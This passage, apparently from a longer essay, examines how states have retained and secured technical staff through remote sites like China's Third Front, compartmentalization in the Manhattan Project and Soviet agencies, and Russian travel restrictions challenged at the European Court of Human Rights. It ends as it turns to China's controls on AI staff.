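Urban Chinese at the time belonged to work units, employers that provided housing, schooling and medical care as well as wages. City residents could get some of these services elsewhere, but a factory in a mountain valley had to provide them all. Workers joked that their factory had everything except a crematorium. The larger factories had a clinic, a kindergarten, a grain shop, baths and an outdoor cinema on the basketball court.

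This arrangement did much to keep workers in place, since leaving the job meant losing their housing, schooling and rations. It also took up managers' time. In the early 1980s, commentators in the *People's Daily* complained that factory directors could not concentrate on production because they had to deal with housing, education and even marriages.

Kendall (2025), in *Ordinary Life Within an Extraordinary Project*, argues that outsiders exaggerate how strange life on the Third Front was. He spent five summers among Base 083 retirees, mostly in a residential area outside Guiyang, Guizhou's capital. He relied on everyday conversation, partly because few would agree to formal interviews. The retirees remembered the first years as hard and the later ones as fairly routine. In 1975, workers at one factory did extra labor to build a 700-meter road that would shorten an already short commute.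 Some of the retirees' complaints, such as maternity leave of only 56 days, applied to workers throughout China.

His comparison with Beijing is especially useful because it suggests what these workers would have had without the move. The residential area serving the Beijing Tube Factory never had enough housing, so many workers rented rooms from farmers or commuted a long way from the city. A finished Third Front factory could offer homes and welfare closer to the job, and living standards there were well above those in the rest of Guizhou. Tang (2022) goes further and describes Third Front workers as beneficiaries of the Cold War, which justified their privileges.

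The comparison has limits. Kendall mostly met people whose factories later moved successfully to Guiyang, and workers from factories that went bankrupt may remember things differently. The first arrivals also had a much worse time than those who came in the 1970s. One woman recalled that people in her group from Beijing burst into tears when they saw the conditions and begged their leaders to send them back. Kendall accepts that life in an established coastal factory was still better.

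### What remoteness did to the work

Most Base 083 factories took three or four years to begin operating. Workers had to flatten mountainsides with picks and bring in roads, water and electricity before they could install anything. Remoteness was not the only cause of the delay, because the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies within the Party and society, disrupted factories everywhere in the same years. A lack of skilled people is unlikely to be the main reason, since the base belonged to the ministry that controlled nearly all of China's scarce electronics expertise.

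Haste made the delays worse. From 1969 officials promoted the Three Simultaneities, a policy of surveying, designing and building a project at the same time. Meyskens (2015), in *Third Front Railroads and Industrial Modernity in Late Maoist China*, used provincial archives to trace the arguments this caused on the railways. When technical staff said they needed more time because machinery and materials had not arrived, managers, usually military men, accused them of a "slavish comprador philosophy", meaning that they worshipped foreign machines and forgot the power of the masses. The managers then often set an even earlier deadline.

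The technicians were right about the likely result. Teams built structures before anyone knew whether the ground would hold them, and sometimes before a design existed. A major line from Xiangfan to Chongqing opened in 1973 but was not really fit for use until 1979. Supplies were short throughout, so workers moved heavy machinery by hand and used dirt and straw in place of cement. On the 1,100-kilometer line from Chengdu to Kunming, 2,100 members of the army's railway corps died. That count excludes the rural militias, which supplied most of the labor across all Third Front railways.

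Fear of war and the politics of the time, not isolation, caused the Three Simultaneities. But a remote site made such a policy more harmful, because a missing part could take weeks to replace and the nearest alternative supplier might be across a mountain range.

The factories produced little for what they cost. Naughton writes that many made nothing, and that many others turned out tiny batches that workers assembled more or less by hand. The Second Automobile Works had handpicked staff and advanced machinery but made very few trucks in the mountains. Naughton also argues that the plants never had any concrete military benefit. Meyskens objects that growth is the wrong test because the campaign's purpose was security. He adds that it gave western China over 8,000 kilometers of railway, which people still use. The military case is impossible to settle because nobody attacked, but half-finished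 machine shops would probably have added little in a war.

### Morale and separated families

The best records of morale come from the railway sites, where most of the workers were farmers, not engineers. Officials there relied on study sessions, at which workers described how they had suffered before the revolution and then promised to endure any hardship. According to archival reports, workers left these sessions more committed. Meyskens doubts this because managers had to keep holding them. The message still seems to have had some effect, since nearly all the railway workers who published memoirs took pride in what they had built.

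In at least one campaign, managers also had workers write home that they were well and that relatives should not visit. Families wrote back that the Party was looking after them and that their sons should not come home before the job was done, even for the Spring Festival. Meyskens infers from the campaign that a noticeable number of workers were ready to abandon their posts.

Factory staff who had moved from the cities often had their families with them, which removed one reason to leave. They were still far from parents and old friends, and the train ride alone took more than two days from Beijing.

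### Who left when leaving became possible

From about 1980 China's leaders lost interest in the mountain factories and favored the coast. Subsidies shrank, restrictions on changing jobs loosened, and people began to leave. A retiree whom Kendall calls Old Liu said the intellectuals at his factory had come willingly, found conditions harsh, and used their connections during the reform years to transfer back to the cities. Local recruits like him lacked the educational credentials to follow, he said, and when Kendall asked whether they had been satisfied, he answered that they had been satisfied with having no choice.

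This is only one man's account, but it fits the "brain drain" that Third Front factories complained of in the 1980s and 1990s. It also suggests a weakness in relocation as a way to retain staff, since the people other employers want most leave first once the rules relax. Those are the people the slogan was meant to recruit. However, Kendall cites research on a small arsenal that had become too comfortable for many of its workers to want to leave by the 1980s.

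The factories left too. Of the 21 that Base 083 had acquired by the mid-1970s, six moved to the suburbs of Guiyang in the early 1990s, a seventh moved in part, and most of the others went bankrupt. Some of the electronics firms had already opened offices, and later substantial operations, in Shenzhen, the new export zone next to Hong Kong. The Second Automobile Works eventually moved to Wuhan, where it formed joint ventures with foreign carmakers. The army transferred 20,000 construction troops to Shenzhen between 1979 and 1982, often at very short notice. Naughton regards this migration as vivid evidence of the economic cost of the remote sites. The same people and firms became productive once they were in a city, although by then they also had foreign technology and a consumer market.

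### Local benefits two decades later

The regions that received the factories did gain from them. Fan and Zou measured this by comparing 73 prefectures (administrative areas that typically have about four million people) inside the Third Front region. As with Russia's science cities, the comparison relies on the sites having been chosen for military reasons. Here, the planners wanted rugged land near a railway. After accounting for those two features, Fan and Zou found that the investment a prefecture received was unrelated to how developed it had been beforehand. As a second check, they used the timing of railway construction, since prefectures that got their railway slightly too late received few factories.

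In their 2017 draft, Fan and Zou also estimated the effect on private manufacturing in 2004. For each additional percentage point of a prefecture's workers that Third Front plants employed in 1985, private manufacturers employed 1.6 points more in 2004 by the first method and 2.1 points more by the second. Both effects are large, because the average share was only 2.7 percent. By the second method, private firms were also about 10 percent more productive and manufacturing wages about 3 percent higher. Fan and Zou excluded any firm with state shares and found similar results for small firms and for firms founded before the main wave of privatization, so the old factories had not simply changed owners. Skills and contacts probably spread from the plants to new businesses nearby.

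The published version, *Industrialization from scratch* (Fan and Zou, 2021), reaches the same conclusion about local growth and adds that the campaign reduced inequality between regions. It also finds that the Third Front probably made the national economy less efficient, because the same investment would have produced more on the coast and the spillovers were no stronger in poorer places.

This doesn't show that relocation was good for the program or its staff. The program was meant to produce weapons and machinery in the 1960s and 1970s, and a private workshop that opened in 1995 didn't help with that. The people who gained were largely local. The draft finds no effect on migration into these prefectures, but a larger share of their manufacturing workers had come from the surrounding countryside. An engineer from Shanghai who spent twenty years in a valley may have taught a future entrepreneur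 a great deal and still have been worse off than if he had stayed home.

### The nuclear sites in Qinghai and Gansu

China's nuclear weapons program is the strongest case in favor of relocation. Its main sites, in the northwestern provinces of Qinghai and Gansu, date from 1958, before the Third Front. Plant 221 stood on a grassland in Qinghai more than 3,000 meters above sea level, and the authorities removed thousands of herders to make room for it. Its staff developed and assembled the first bombs. In Gansu, a plant at Lanzhou enriched uranium, and Plant 404, in the desert farther west, shaped the uranium into the core of the first bomb.

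Conditions were at least as bad as at the later factories. The Soviet Union withdrew its advisers in 1960, and the staff went hungry during the famine. Even so, China exploded an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967. The 32 months between them remain the shortest such interval of any nuclear power.

The leading scientists disappeared from public life for much longer than that. Wang Ganchang, a physicist with an international reputation, took the name Wang Jing in 1961 and used it for 17 years. Deng Jiaxian told his wife in 1958 that he was changing jobs and could not say where he was going or what he would do. The public learned of his role in 1986, shortly before he died. Yu Min, who led the work on the theory of the hydrogen bomb, stayed anonymous until 1988. The evidence about their morale is weak because most of it comes from official tributes, which emphasize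 willing sacrifice. But they certainly gave up years of open publication and contact with foreign colleagues.

Remoteness cannot explain why the bomb program succeeded, because the Third Front factories were just as remote and mostly produced little. Priority is a better explanation, since the bomb program had a few main sites and first claim on the country's best physicists, while the Third Front spread scarce engineers and machinery over about 1,100 projects. The bomb designers also worked toward a single test that would show whether they had succeeded, whereas a factory manager under the Three Simultaneities could report a plant as finished when it barely worked.

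The program was also less remote than its reputation, since much of the theoretical work took place in Beijing. In the autumn of 1965 Yu took a team to Shanghai to use a computer, and in about three months they found the approach that led to the hydrogen bomb. The state sent people to the grassland and the desert for work with explosives and nuclear material, which needed space and distance from cities, but it let the theorists work where the computers were.

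Around 1970 the weapons designers moved from Qinghai to the mountains of northern Sichuan as part of the Third Front. Their academy later moved its headquarters to Mianyang, a city northeast of Chengdu that had received other Third Front projects. In *Mianyang*, Chen describes the Third Front as one of the legacies that contributed to the city's recent growth.

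## Compartmentalization and its effect on technical work

Secret programs use fences and distance to limit whom their staff can meet outside, and compartmentalization to limit what staff can learn from each other inside. The need-to-know rule behind compartmentalization is old. *Accounting for Secrets* (Harrison 2013) reports that in 1927 the Soviet leadership resolved that officials should disclose secret matters only to people who absolutely had to know them, and called this a well-tested principle. The Bolsheviks had learned it as an underground party before they took power.

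A clearance depends on the person rather than the task. The KGB decided what level of access, if any, each Soviet government employee could have, considering family background and political loyalty as well as professional qualifications.

Ordinary division of labour splits up the work without restricting knowledge. In a car factory, a door fitter can walk over to the paint shop and ask why the doors keep arriving scratched. Under compartmentalization, the fitter and the painters need permission to have that conversation, and the fitter may not know the paint shop exists.

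### Counting the contacts

A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a program with 300 staff has 44,850 pairs of people who could talk about their work. If managers split the staff into ten sealed groups of 30, each group has 435 pairs. That leaves 4,350 pairs who could talk across the whole program, about 10 percent of the original number.

Compartmentalization limits the damage from a leak. One disloyal employee could find out and pass on anything the 300 people know in the open program, but only what 30 people know in the divided one. To learn everything in the divided program, a foreign intelligence service would have to recruit someone in each of the ten groups. This protection is more valuable when turnover is high, as it was at the American wartime sites, because each person who quits takes away only a fragment of the information.

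The calculation leaves out the people at the top, who have to fit the pieces together. Letting the ten group leaders talk to each other adds only 45 pairs, but then ten people know something about every part of the program. At the Soviet bomb laboratory in Arzamas-16, the chief designer, Yuli Khariton, held much of this knowledge and had bodyguards around the clock. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes advice that Yakov Zeldovich, a physicist there, gave his colleague Andrei Sakharov in 1949. Zeldovich said that the less Sakharov knew about things that didn't concern him, the better off he would be, because Khariton had "taken on the burden of knowing it all".

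Sealing the groups also hinders technical work. Suppose an engineer is stuck on a problem that exactly one other person in the program has already solved. If managers assigned people to groups at random, the chance that this person is in the engineer's own group would be 29 in 299, again about 10 percent. The same odds apply to an error that only one other person would recognize. Sensible managers would improve the odds by grouping related specialists, but in research nobody knows beforehand which specialties will turn out to be related. Two groups may also build the same tool without finding out. A message from one group to another has to go through both leaders, who may not understand why it matters.

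*Los Alamos From Below*, by the physicist Richard Feynman, shows what an outsider can contribute. Before the Los Alamos laboratory was ready, Feynman's superiors sent him to Chicago to visit each research group and learn its problems. He asked one group why it didn't try a different method, and within half an hour a researcher had solved a problem that had occupied the group for three months. Feynman was an unusual visitor and the story is his own account, but the group could have used his suggestion at any point in those three months.

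The pair count measures possible contacts, not productivity. Most pairs in a program of 300 have nothing useful to tell each other, and an employee would need almost 25 hours to talk to every colleague for five minutes. Cutting the number of pairs by 90 percent could seriously damage a research project but have little effect on a production line.

### The dispute inside the Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, who took charge of the American bomb project in September 1942, regarded compartmentalization as the heart of security. In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), he also defended it as efficient. He argued that people who knew only their own part would concentrate on it, and that the project existed to make a weapon rather than to satisfy scientists' curiosity. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could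 travel between sites without Groves's permission.

Some evidence supports Groves's claim about efficiency. At the Oak Ridge plant that separated uranium magnetically, young women with no scientific training ran the machines by watching dials and turning knobs, without knowing what the machines did. Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who supervised the plant, noticed that they produced more than the scientists who had developed the process. The scientists agreed to a production race and lost. Nichols thought the scientists lost because they couldn't resist investigating every small movement of a dial, whereas the operators corrected it and carried on.

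Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, believed that the compartmentalization rule had delayed the bomb. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Energy Department history, reports that Groves disliked him instantly and considered him troublesome at best and an enemy agent at worst. In February 1944, Szilard prepared notes for a meeting with Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research. The notes, *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (Szilard, 1944), give specific examples of lost time.

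At Columbia University, Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi studied fission while Harold Urey studied how to separate uranium's isotopes. From autumn 1940, the authorities prohibited free exchange between such groups. Szilard and Fermi had already made the relevant measurements, but didn't realize that separated uranium would make a small bomb possible. The US government learned this in mid-1941 from Britain, where, Szilard wrote, physicists had been free to discuss fission and isotope separation together.

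His comparison is less conclusive than it looks. In March 1940, several months before the American restriction began, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls worked out in Birmingham that a small bomb was possible. American physicists could still talk to each other then, but they hadn't noticed this. The restriction therefore doesn't explain why they first missed the idea, though it may explain why they continued to miss it.

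A second example is more convincing because the missing fact was simple. Nobody told Szilard that Urey's project had the compound uranium tetrafluoride, so he couldn't try to make uranium metal from it with magnesium until the middle of 1942. The method worked in the first few experiments, and a college professor later developed it to produce two tons of metal a day. Szilard believed he could have introduced it in 1941 and saved the money the project spent on a different process.

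Szilard also described what Chicago scientists called the "question-answer game", in which planners would ask them a narrow question. When the planners asked how far apart reactors should be for safety, the scientists made the most pessimistic assumptions they could think of and recommended ten miles. The designers of the Hanford plutonium plant therefore spaced the first three reactors about ten miles apart, at a site that needed 180 miles of roads and 160 miles of railway. Szilard wrote that the planners would have received a very different answer if they had asked for a reasonable compromise between safety and cost. In another case, a committee he belonged to never saw the text of its own recommendation.

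The restrictions hurt morale too. According to Szilard, one could almost have graphed morale in Chicago by counting the lit office windows after dinner. By early 1944 the windows were dark, and he thought the scientists were working without enthusiasm.

Szilard's notes are evidence from an interested party, and not all of his complaints are about compartmentalization. Many concern committees that ignored scientists, the power of the DuPont company, or discrimination against researchers born abroad. He was also annoyed that nobody had supported his own reactor design. Most of the delays he attributed to divided information happened before Groves took over, so they are evidence against the rule more than against how Groves applied it. His forecasts were too gloomy. He gave the Hanford reactors and one of the uranium separation plants no better than even odds of working, but they all worked.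 He also thought it inconceivable that a key scientist would give technical information to the enemy, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team, was already passing the project's secrets to the Soviet Union, then an ally.

Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* describes a memo by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director at Los Alamos, as an attempt at a middle ground between the full exchange most scientists wanted and Groves's rule. Under the compromise, the laboratory was isolated and fenced, and its senior scientists discussed the project's hardest problems with each other at a weekly colloquium. The Nuclear Museum calls this an exception for the top echelon, since most workers elsewhere had to "stick to [their] knitting".

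Openness within Los Alamos clearly helped when plans changed. In the summer of 1944, measurements showed that plutonium from the reactors wouldn't work in the simpler of the two bomb designs, and within weeks Oppenheimer had reorganized the laboratory around the harder one. Bomb designers who weren't allowed to hear about those measurements would have kept working on a plutonium bomb that couldn't work. The same openness helped Fuchs spy, since he arrived that August and could attend the colloquium. Nobody can say how much sooner the bomb would have been ready without compartmentalization, because there was no second Manhattan Project to compare. Szilard admitted that it wasn't possible to measure the most important loss, the methods that nobody had invented.

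### Ignorance as a danger at Oak Ridge

Feynman tells a story in which the rule nearly caused an accident. Staff at Oak Ridge kept mismeasuring enriched uranium, despite instructions from Los Alamos. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see for himself. The Army objected because it wanted to keep information about the bomb at Los Alamos, but eventually let him go.

At the plant, Segrè saw workers moving a large container of uranium solution. He asked whether they planned to handle the enriched uranium the same way, and they said yes. The officers in charge knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much at once, so they had concluded that there was no danger. They didn't know that water slows neutrons and makes them far more effective at causing fission. A small fraction of the amount needed for a bomb, dissolved in water, could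 start a chain reaction. It wouldn't explode like a bomb, but the radiation could kill anyone nearby.

Los Alamos physicists then calculated how much material could safely be in one place, and Feynman went to Oak Ridge to explain the results. Oppenheimer had told him to say, if the Army resisted, that Los Alamos couldn't accept responsibility for the safety of the plant unless its staff understood how the hazard worked. An officer thought about it for a few minutes and agreed. The engineers then redesigned parts of the plant.

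This is one man's account, told about thirty years later, and he enjoyed a good story. But the physics is right, and the case shows a general problem with need-to-know. The officers decided what Oak Ridge needed to know based on the information they had, which didn't include the fact that mattered. The hazard remained long after the staff knew about it. In 1958, uranium solution collected in a drum at Oak Ridge and started a chain reaction that irradiated eight workers.

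### Feynman's computing group

Los Alamos also had a group of young soldiers with technical training who ran punched-card machines to calculate how the plutonium bomb would behave as explosives squeezed its core. The Army had brought them there without telling them what the numbers were for, and they had finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman took over the group, Oppenheimer got permission from the security office for Feynman to explain the purpose. Feynman recalled a "complete transformation". The soldiers worked at night without supervision, invented better procedures, and completed nine problems in the next three months, nine times their earlier rate.

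The group also changed its methods. Each problem required the soldiers to pass a deck of cards through a series of machines repeatedly, and while one machine was busy the others could be idle. They began using a different color of card for each problem so that several decks could go through the machines at once. An account by Microsoft compares this technique to the pipelines in later supercomputers and attributes the whole improvement to it.

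According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the time for a single calculation fell from three months to less than three weeks, an improvement of at least four times. If the group also ran two or three problems at once, the combined improvement would be about as large as Feynman reported. Overlapping the problems may explain a factor of two or three. The remaining factor of about four would include everything else that changed, such as a new manager, more practice, longer hours, a better procedure, and the soldiers' knowledge of what they were doing.

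Disclosure may have caused some of those changes. By Feynman's account, the soldiers invented improvements because they understood the problem, and it is hard to improve a calculation without knowing which parts matter. The case is good evidence that knowing the purpose helped. But no second group got the colored cards without an explanation, so it is poor evidence that knowing the purpose caused the whole ninefold increase.

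### What the Soviet Union spent on tracking secrets

Somebody has to record who has received which secret, and this takes time away from other work. Harrison, an economic historian, used the archive of the KGB in Soviet Lithuania to estimate how much time it takes.

Soviet officials tracked every secret document from creation to destruction. The typist recorded the number of copies and where each one went, and the sender and recipient both entered it in ledgers. Officials took regular inventories, which at least two people had to sign, and signed another certificate when they burned a document. The ledgers and inventories were often secret, so officials had to track those too. When one Lithuanian office changed hands in 1965, the inventory listed 13 ledgers of correspondence, totaling about 2,600 pages, and only 1,400 pages of documents in files. Harrison compares the system to a turnover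 tax, because officials had to repeat the paperwork each time a document moved.

He used descriptions in the archive's electronic catalogue to sort files by subject, then counted them. He excluded operational case files and concentrated on the 1,003 management files from 1954 to 1982, a fairly stable period. Of these, 34 percent dealt with tracking secrets and 20 percent with police work. For comparison, London's police spent about 5 percent of their budget on general paperwork in the mid-2000s, and the US government's spending to protect classified information in 2010 was about 3 percent of relevant labor costs.

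The one-third figure is hard to apply to other organizations. The KGB was probably more secretive than an ordinary ministry, and Harrison says that some of the assumptions needed to generalize look flimsy. His count covers only surviving files, and officials seem to have burned many ledgers, so the true share may have been higher. The comparison with his benchmarks is rough, because they measure money and a share of files is not the same as a share of working hours. The figure is even less useful for a research laboratory, where secrecy may do the most harm by preventing conversations, which leaves no paperwork to count.

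Secrecy could also obstruct ordinary business. In *Secrecy, Fear, and Transaction Costs*, Harrison (2012) describes Gulag camps around 1949 that could hardly deal with outsiders without revealing their location, which was a state secret. Officials spent years working around the problem and never solved it. Harrison argues more broadly in his book *Secret Leviathan* (2023) that secrecy made the Soviet regime more secure but the state less capable, and that Soviet leaders accepted this tradeoff. The economist Anders Åslund (2023) reviewed the book as a valuable contribution.

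### Secret patents and later inventions

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered more than 11,000 patent applications into secrecy, about one in 25. An inventor under such an order could not get the patent or tell anyone about the invention, and faced up to two years in prison for disclosing it. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses these orders to measure how secrecy affects later invention. It leaves out the Manhattan Project's patents, which mostly stayed secret after the war.

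NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* explains that Gross compared inventions with long and short periods of secrecy. Comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would have been misleading, because officials had picked the more important inventions for secrecy. The government cancelled nearly all the secrecy orders at once, in November 1945, so an invention from 1941 had usually been secret for years and one from early 1945 for only months.

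Inventions that had been secret for longer received fewer citations in later patents. Patent examiners, not inventors, added most citations in those years, so a citation mainly shows that a later invention was closely related. Gross concludes that a generation of follow-on inventions was missing. Companies were also less likely to patent in a field afterwards if a larger share of their wartime applications in it had become secret. This effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small companies and those without government research contracts.

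Gross also searched DuPont's product catalogues for chemical terms that first appeared in wartime patents. A typical edition contained about 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents. The 1944 and 1946 editions contained almost none of the terms from secret patents, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. The policy did achieve its purpose, since new technical words from secret patents rarely appeared in print until after the war.

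This is the most careful evidence that withholding technical information prevents people from building on it, but it concerns secrecy between companies rather than between teams in one program. The orders also took away patent rights, so some companies may have left a field because it was no longer profitable, or kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Neither would happen inside a state laboratory. Secrecy between teams probably also prevents people from building on each other's work, though the effect may be larger or smaller.

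### The A-12 and the Skunk Works

Compartmentalization can also keep information from the people who are supposed to supervise a program. In 1988 the US Navy gave McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics a contract of about $4.8 billion to develop the A-12, a carrier-based stealth attack aircraft, as a special access program. In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney reviewed the country's major aircraft projects and told Congress that the A-12 was on course. About five weeks later the companies told the Navy that the aircraft would be seriously late and would cost more than they could absorb. Cheney cancelled it in January 1991, before any had flown.

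The Navy's own inquiry, led by the lawyer Chester Paul Beach, found that analysts with access to the program had already projected large overruns, but managers had preferred more optimistic estimates and the warnings didn't reach Cheney in time. The special access rules limited how many independent experts could examine the figures, and they made the analysts easier to ignore because the analysts couldn't take their concerns to many other people. But the rules didn't force managers to ignore them, and unclassified weapons programs also run late and over budget, often after similar warnings.

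The contractors also claimed that the government had learned in earlier secret programs how to build stealth aircraft and hadn't shared that knowledge with them. In 2011, the Supreme Court ruled that courts couldn't decide the claim, because a trial would have exposed military secrets. The companies may have been looking for an excuse, but secrecy prevented the public from finding out whether they were, which is itself a failure of oversight.

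Lockheed's Skunk Works, a small division that has built secret aircraft since 1943, is the usual counterexample to the claim that compartmentalization hurts technical work. Its first project, a prototype jet fighter, took 143 days. Its U-2 spy plane first flew about eight months after the government approved it. One of founder Kelly Johnson's rules was to restrict the number of people connected with a project "in an almost vicious manner".

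That rule kept the team small, which reduced the need to divide it. Johnson wanted his designers to work close to the shop floor, where they could see at once whether a part fitted. His rules also called for close daily cooperation with the customer and a monthly review of the expected final cost, which is roughly what the Navy's A-12 program lacked. The Skunk Works was closed to outsiders but fairly open inside, much like a smaller Los Alamos.

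Skunk Works is known for its successes, but it also spent years on a hydrogen-fueled aircraft that never flew, and plenty of small secret teams have presumably failed without anyone hearing of them. Kelly Johnson had excellent engineers and customers willing to pay for speed. The record shows that a team can do fast, original engineering under strict secrecy toward outsiders, but not that the secrecy is the cause.

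### Which tasks divide well

Work divides well when managers can specify each piece in advance and check the result without explaining its purpose. The machine operators at Oak Ridge had such a task, and so does a machinist who cuts a part to a drawing. These workers lose little by not knowing the purpose, because a gauge or a test will catch most of their mistakes. The main exception is safety, because a specification has to include every hazard and its writer may not know them all.

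Research and early design are hard to compartmentalize because nobody can list in advance what each person needs to know. Szilard couldn't have asked for access to uranium tetrafluoride when he didn't know that Urey had any, and an administrator who did know wouldn't have guessed what Szilard could do with it. Need-to-know depends on someone judging correctly what information each person needs. That is reasonable to expect in a mature production process, but researchers are often still looking for the useful connections.

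Much technical work depends partly on knowing its purpose. Feynman's soldiers could carry out each step of a calculation without knowing what it was for, but they had trouble improving the procedure. A manager who needs only the steps carried out can keep the staff ignorant with little loss, at least until something goes wrong or the deadline is moved up.

A program small enough to fit in one team can avoid most of these losses by keeping outsiders away and letting its members talk to each other. A program that needs thousands of people has to draw boundaries somewhere. Boundaries do the least harm where one stage hands a finished product to the next, as when a plant enriches uranium for the laboratory that designs the bomb. Even there, no one noticed the danger until Segrè visited the plant in person.

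## Travel and exit controls

People under exit controls can live where they like and see whom they like within the country, so a state can impose the controls on engineers in ordinary offices, without a fence or a remote site. China has reportedly begun to apply such controls to some of its leading AI staff.

### Five degrees of control

The mildest travel control requires workers to tell a security office where and when they are traveling, but they don't need its permission to go. Someone determined to defect can still report the trip and leave, so the requirement mainly gives investigators a record to check. Reporting takes an honest scientist little time, but a long notice period can rule out accepting a late invitation to give a talk.

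Requiring approval for foreign travel lets officials refuse a trip and forces a would-be defector to give them a believable reason for it. The requirement also hinders honest researchers, who may miss conferences when approval comes late and may stop receiving invitations from foreign hosts if they often cancel. Some researchers presumably never apply, to avoid attracting attention. If the rule covers families, a defector may have to leave a spouse and children behind, which probably deters more people than any paperwork.

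Passport surrender means an employer or ministry keeps the traveler's passport between trips. This makes it hard to travel abroad without approval. It also gives the employer power over people who resign.

The theory behind a cooling-off period after secret work is that secrets go out of date. A five-year wait greatly reduces the value of a defector who knows this year's designs, but has much less effect on the value of one with rare general skills. It can also keep a scientist from foreign conferences and jobs for those five years, a drawback that anyone considering secret work has to take into account.

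An exit ban makes it illegal for a person to leave the country, either for a fixed term or indefinitely. Anyone under a ban who wants to defect in person must cross the border illegally. People under a ban can still keep up scientific contacts or disclose secrets by email and video call, unless other rules prevent it.

### Who may not leave Russia

Under a 1993 Russian law, anyone who receives access to state secrets agrees to possible limits on travel and privacy. A 1996 law allows the state to restrict foreign travel by people who have seen information in the top two grades of secrecy, if their contract provides for it. The restriction can last up to five years from their last access to such information, and an interagency commission could extend it to ten. The European Court of Human Rights' *Bartik v. Russia* (2006) sets out both laws.

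Russia amended its exit rules from February 2024. According to a notice from prosecutors in Novosibirsk, a commission now decides whether to restrict foreign travel for people whose office gives them automatic access to secrets, while authorized officials decide for everyone else. People under restriction may leave temporarily for reasons such as a close relative's death or urgent medical treatment, much as residents of the first closed cities could. Knowingly leaving in breach of a restriction is a crime. According to a local government notice from Kostroma region, officials usually make the decision when someone leaves the job, and the employee must sign to confirm they have seen it.

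People who are free to travel may still have to report their trips. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russians with access to state secrets ordered to notify FSB one month* (2024) describes a presidential decree that requires 30 days' notice to the FSB (the domestic security service) and the foreign intelligence service. The decree covers members of parliament and heads of municipalities, as well as judges and lawyers with access to secrets.

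FSB staff face stricter rules. *Russia Bans Fired FSB Agents From Traveling Abroad* (The Moscow Times, 2019) reports that Russia barred serving officers from foreign travel in 2010, after a double agent exposed a spy network, and later barred dismissed officers for five years. In 2023 the lower house of parliament approved a bill to let border guards confiscate the passports of people banned from travel (*Russian Lawmakers Greenlight Expansions for Border Guards to Seize Passports*, The Moscow Times, 2023).

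Appeals have achieved little. A person could petition the interagency commission, but a Moscow court found in 2006 that the commission had held no hearings since June 2004 and that the government had since disbanded it. Courts heard complaints but generally checked only whether the person had seen secrets and whether those were still secret. In 2012 Russia's Constitutional Court ruled that past access alone was not enough and that officials must consider the purpose of the trip and other circumstances. In the later rulings that reached the European Court of Human Rights, lower courts still applied the narrower test.

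### Why the European Court ruled against Russia

Arkadiy Bartik worked from 1977 for Raduga, a state design bureau for rocket and space devices, and resigned in August 1996. Early the next year his father fell ill in Germany, and the authorities refused Bartik a passport until 2001. His workbooks had contained extracts from top-secret documents. When a Moscow court asked Raduga's head of security whether the information was still sensitive, he said it was, and Bartik lost his case. When the restriction ended, he had been unable to travel abroad for 24 years.

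The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against members of the Council of Europe, accepted that the restriction had a basis in Russian law and that national security was a legitimate aim. But it found that the restriction was not "necessary in a democratic society", because nobody had shown how it protected any secret. Alongside its travel bans, the Soviet state had censored mail and forbidden unsupervised contact with foreigners. Russia had abandoned those controls, so Bartik could have passed on what he knew without leaving home. The court also noted that Russia, when it joined the Council of Europe in 1996, had promised to end such restrictions.

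Their reasoning probably understates what a travel ban can do. An engineer can send a number or a drawing in a letter, but much technical skill is hard to write down, so a foreign laboratory would learn far more by employing a weapons engineer for two years. This is a stronger reason to restrict foreign jobs than to stop a man from visiting his sick father.

Russia made a different argument in *Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011). Sergey Soltysyak was an officer at Baikonur, the space launch site that Russia rents in Kazakhstan, and had seen top-secret data on rocket tests. He retired in 2004. The government said that foreign intelligence services or terrorists might get hold of what he knew, and that the state could not easily protect him abroad. It also said that he had signed a contract accepting the travel restriction and received a 20 percent pay rise for it.

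The judges called the danger of abduction "mere conjecture" because nobody had assessed the risk in his case. His signed consent could not make an ineffective measure effective. They also found that Russia was the only member state still restricting private travel by people who had once known secrets, and therefore needed an especially strong justification. Officials had also set the restriction to end about eight months after the legal limit.

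Ten more men won in *Berkovich and Others v. Russia* (2018). Gennadiy Berkovich, who worked on air defense weapons, went to France, China and Greece on business, but his employer kept his passport and refused to return it when he quit. Igor Boldyrev visited his elderly parents in Estonia more than ten times while he was in the army. After he left the army, a court ruled that their poor health was "of no legal significance", and he missed his mother's funeral. Another man, a former FSB investigator, had to stay in Russia because he had seen a top-secret file about a theft of property.

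These men could travel most freely while still employed, when their knowledge was most current. This looks more like a way of retaining staff than of protecting secrets, since it penalizes people for quitting. A less cynical explanation is that an employer can supervise current staff and threaten their careers but has little control over people who have left. The restriction delayed emigration but did not always prevent it. Bartik got his passport in October 2001 and then moved to the United States.

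Someone whom Russia refuses a passport today can no longer challenge the refusal at the court. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, and the European Convention on Human Rights stopped binding it that September. The court can still rule on events before then, and its *Press country profile* lists 12,442 applications against Russia as pending at one point after Russia's departure.

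Russians can no longer get an independent ruling and compensation of a few thousand euros from the European Court of Human Rights, but the court could never make the state let them leave. Russia had not repealed the restriction. By 2018 its main response had been to circulate and publish the *Soltysyak* judgment and set up a working group. Russia remains a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which also protects the freedom to leave a country, but the UN committee that interprets the covenant cannot enforce its views.

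### China's controls on AI staff

Chinese state secrets law requires people in classified posts to get approval for foreign travel, and it imposes a cooling-off period when they leave those posts. Most staff at private AI companies do not hold such posts. Until recently the state had few formal controls on their travel, and it has added new ones one at a time.

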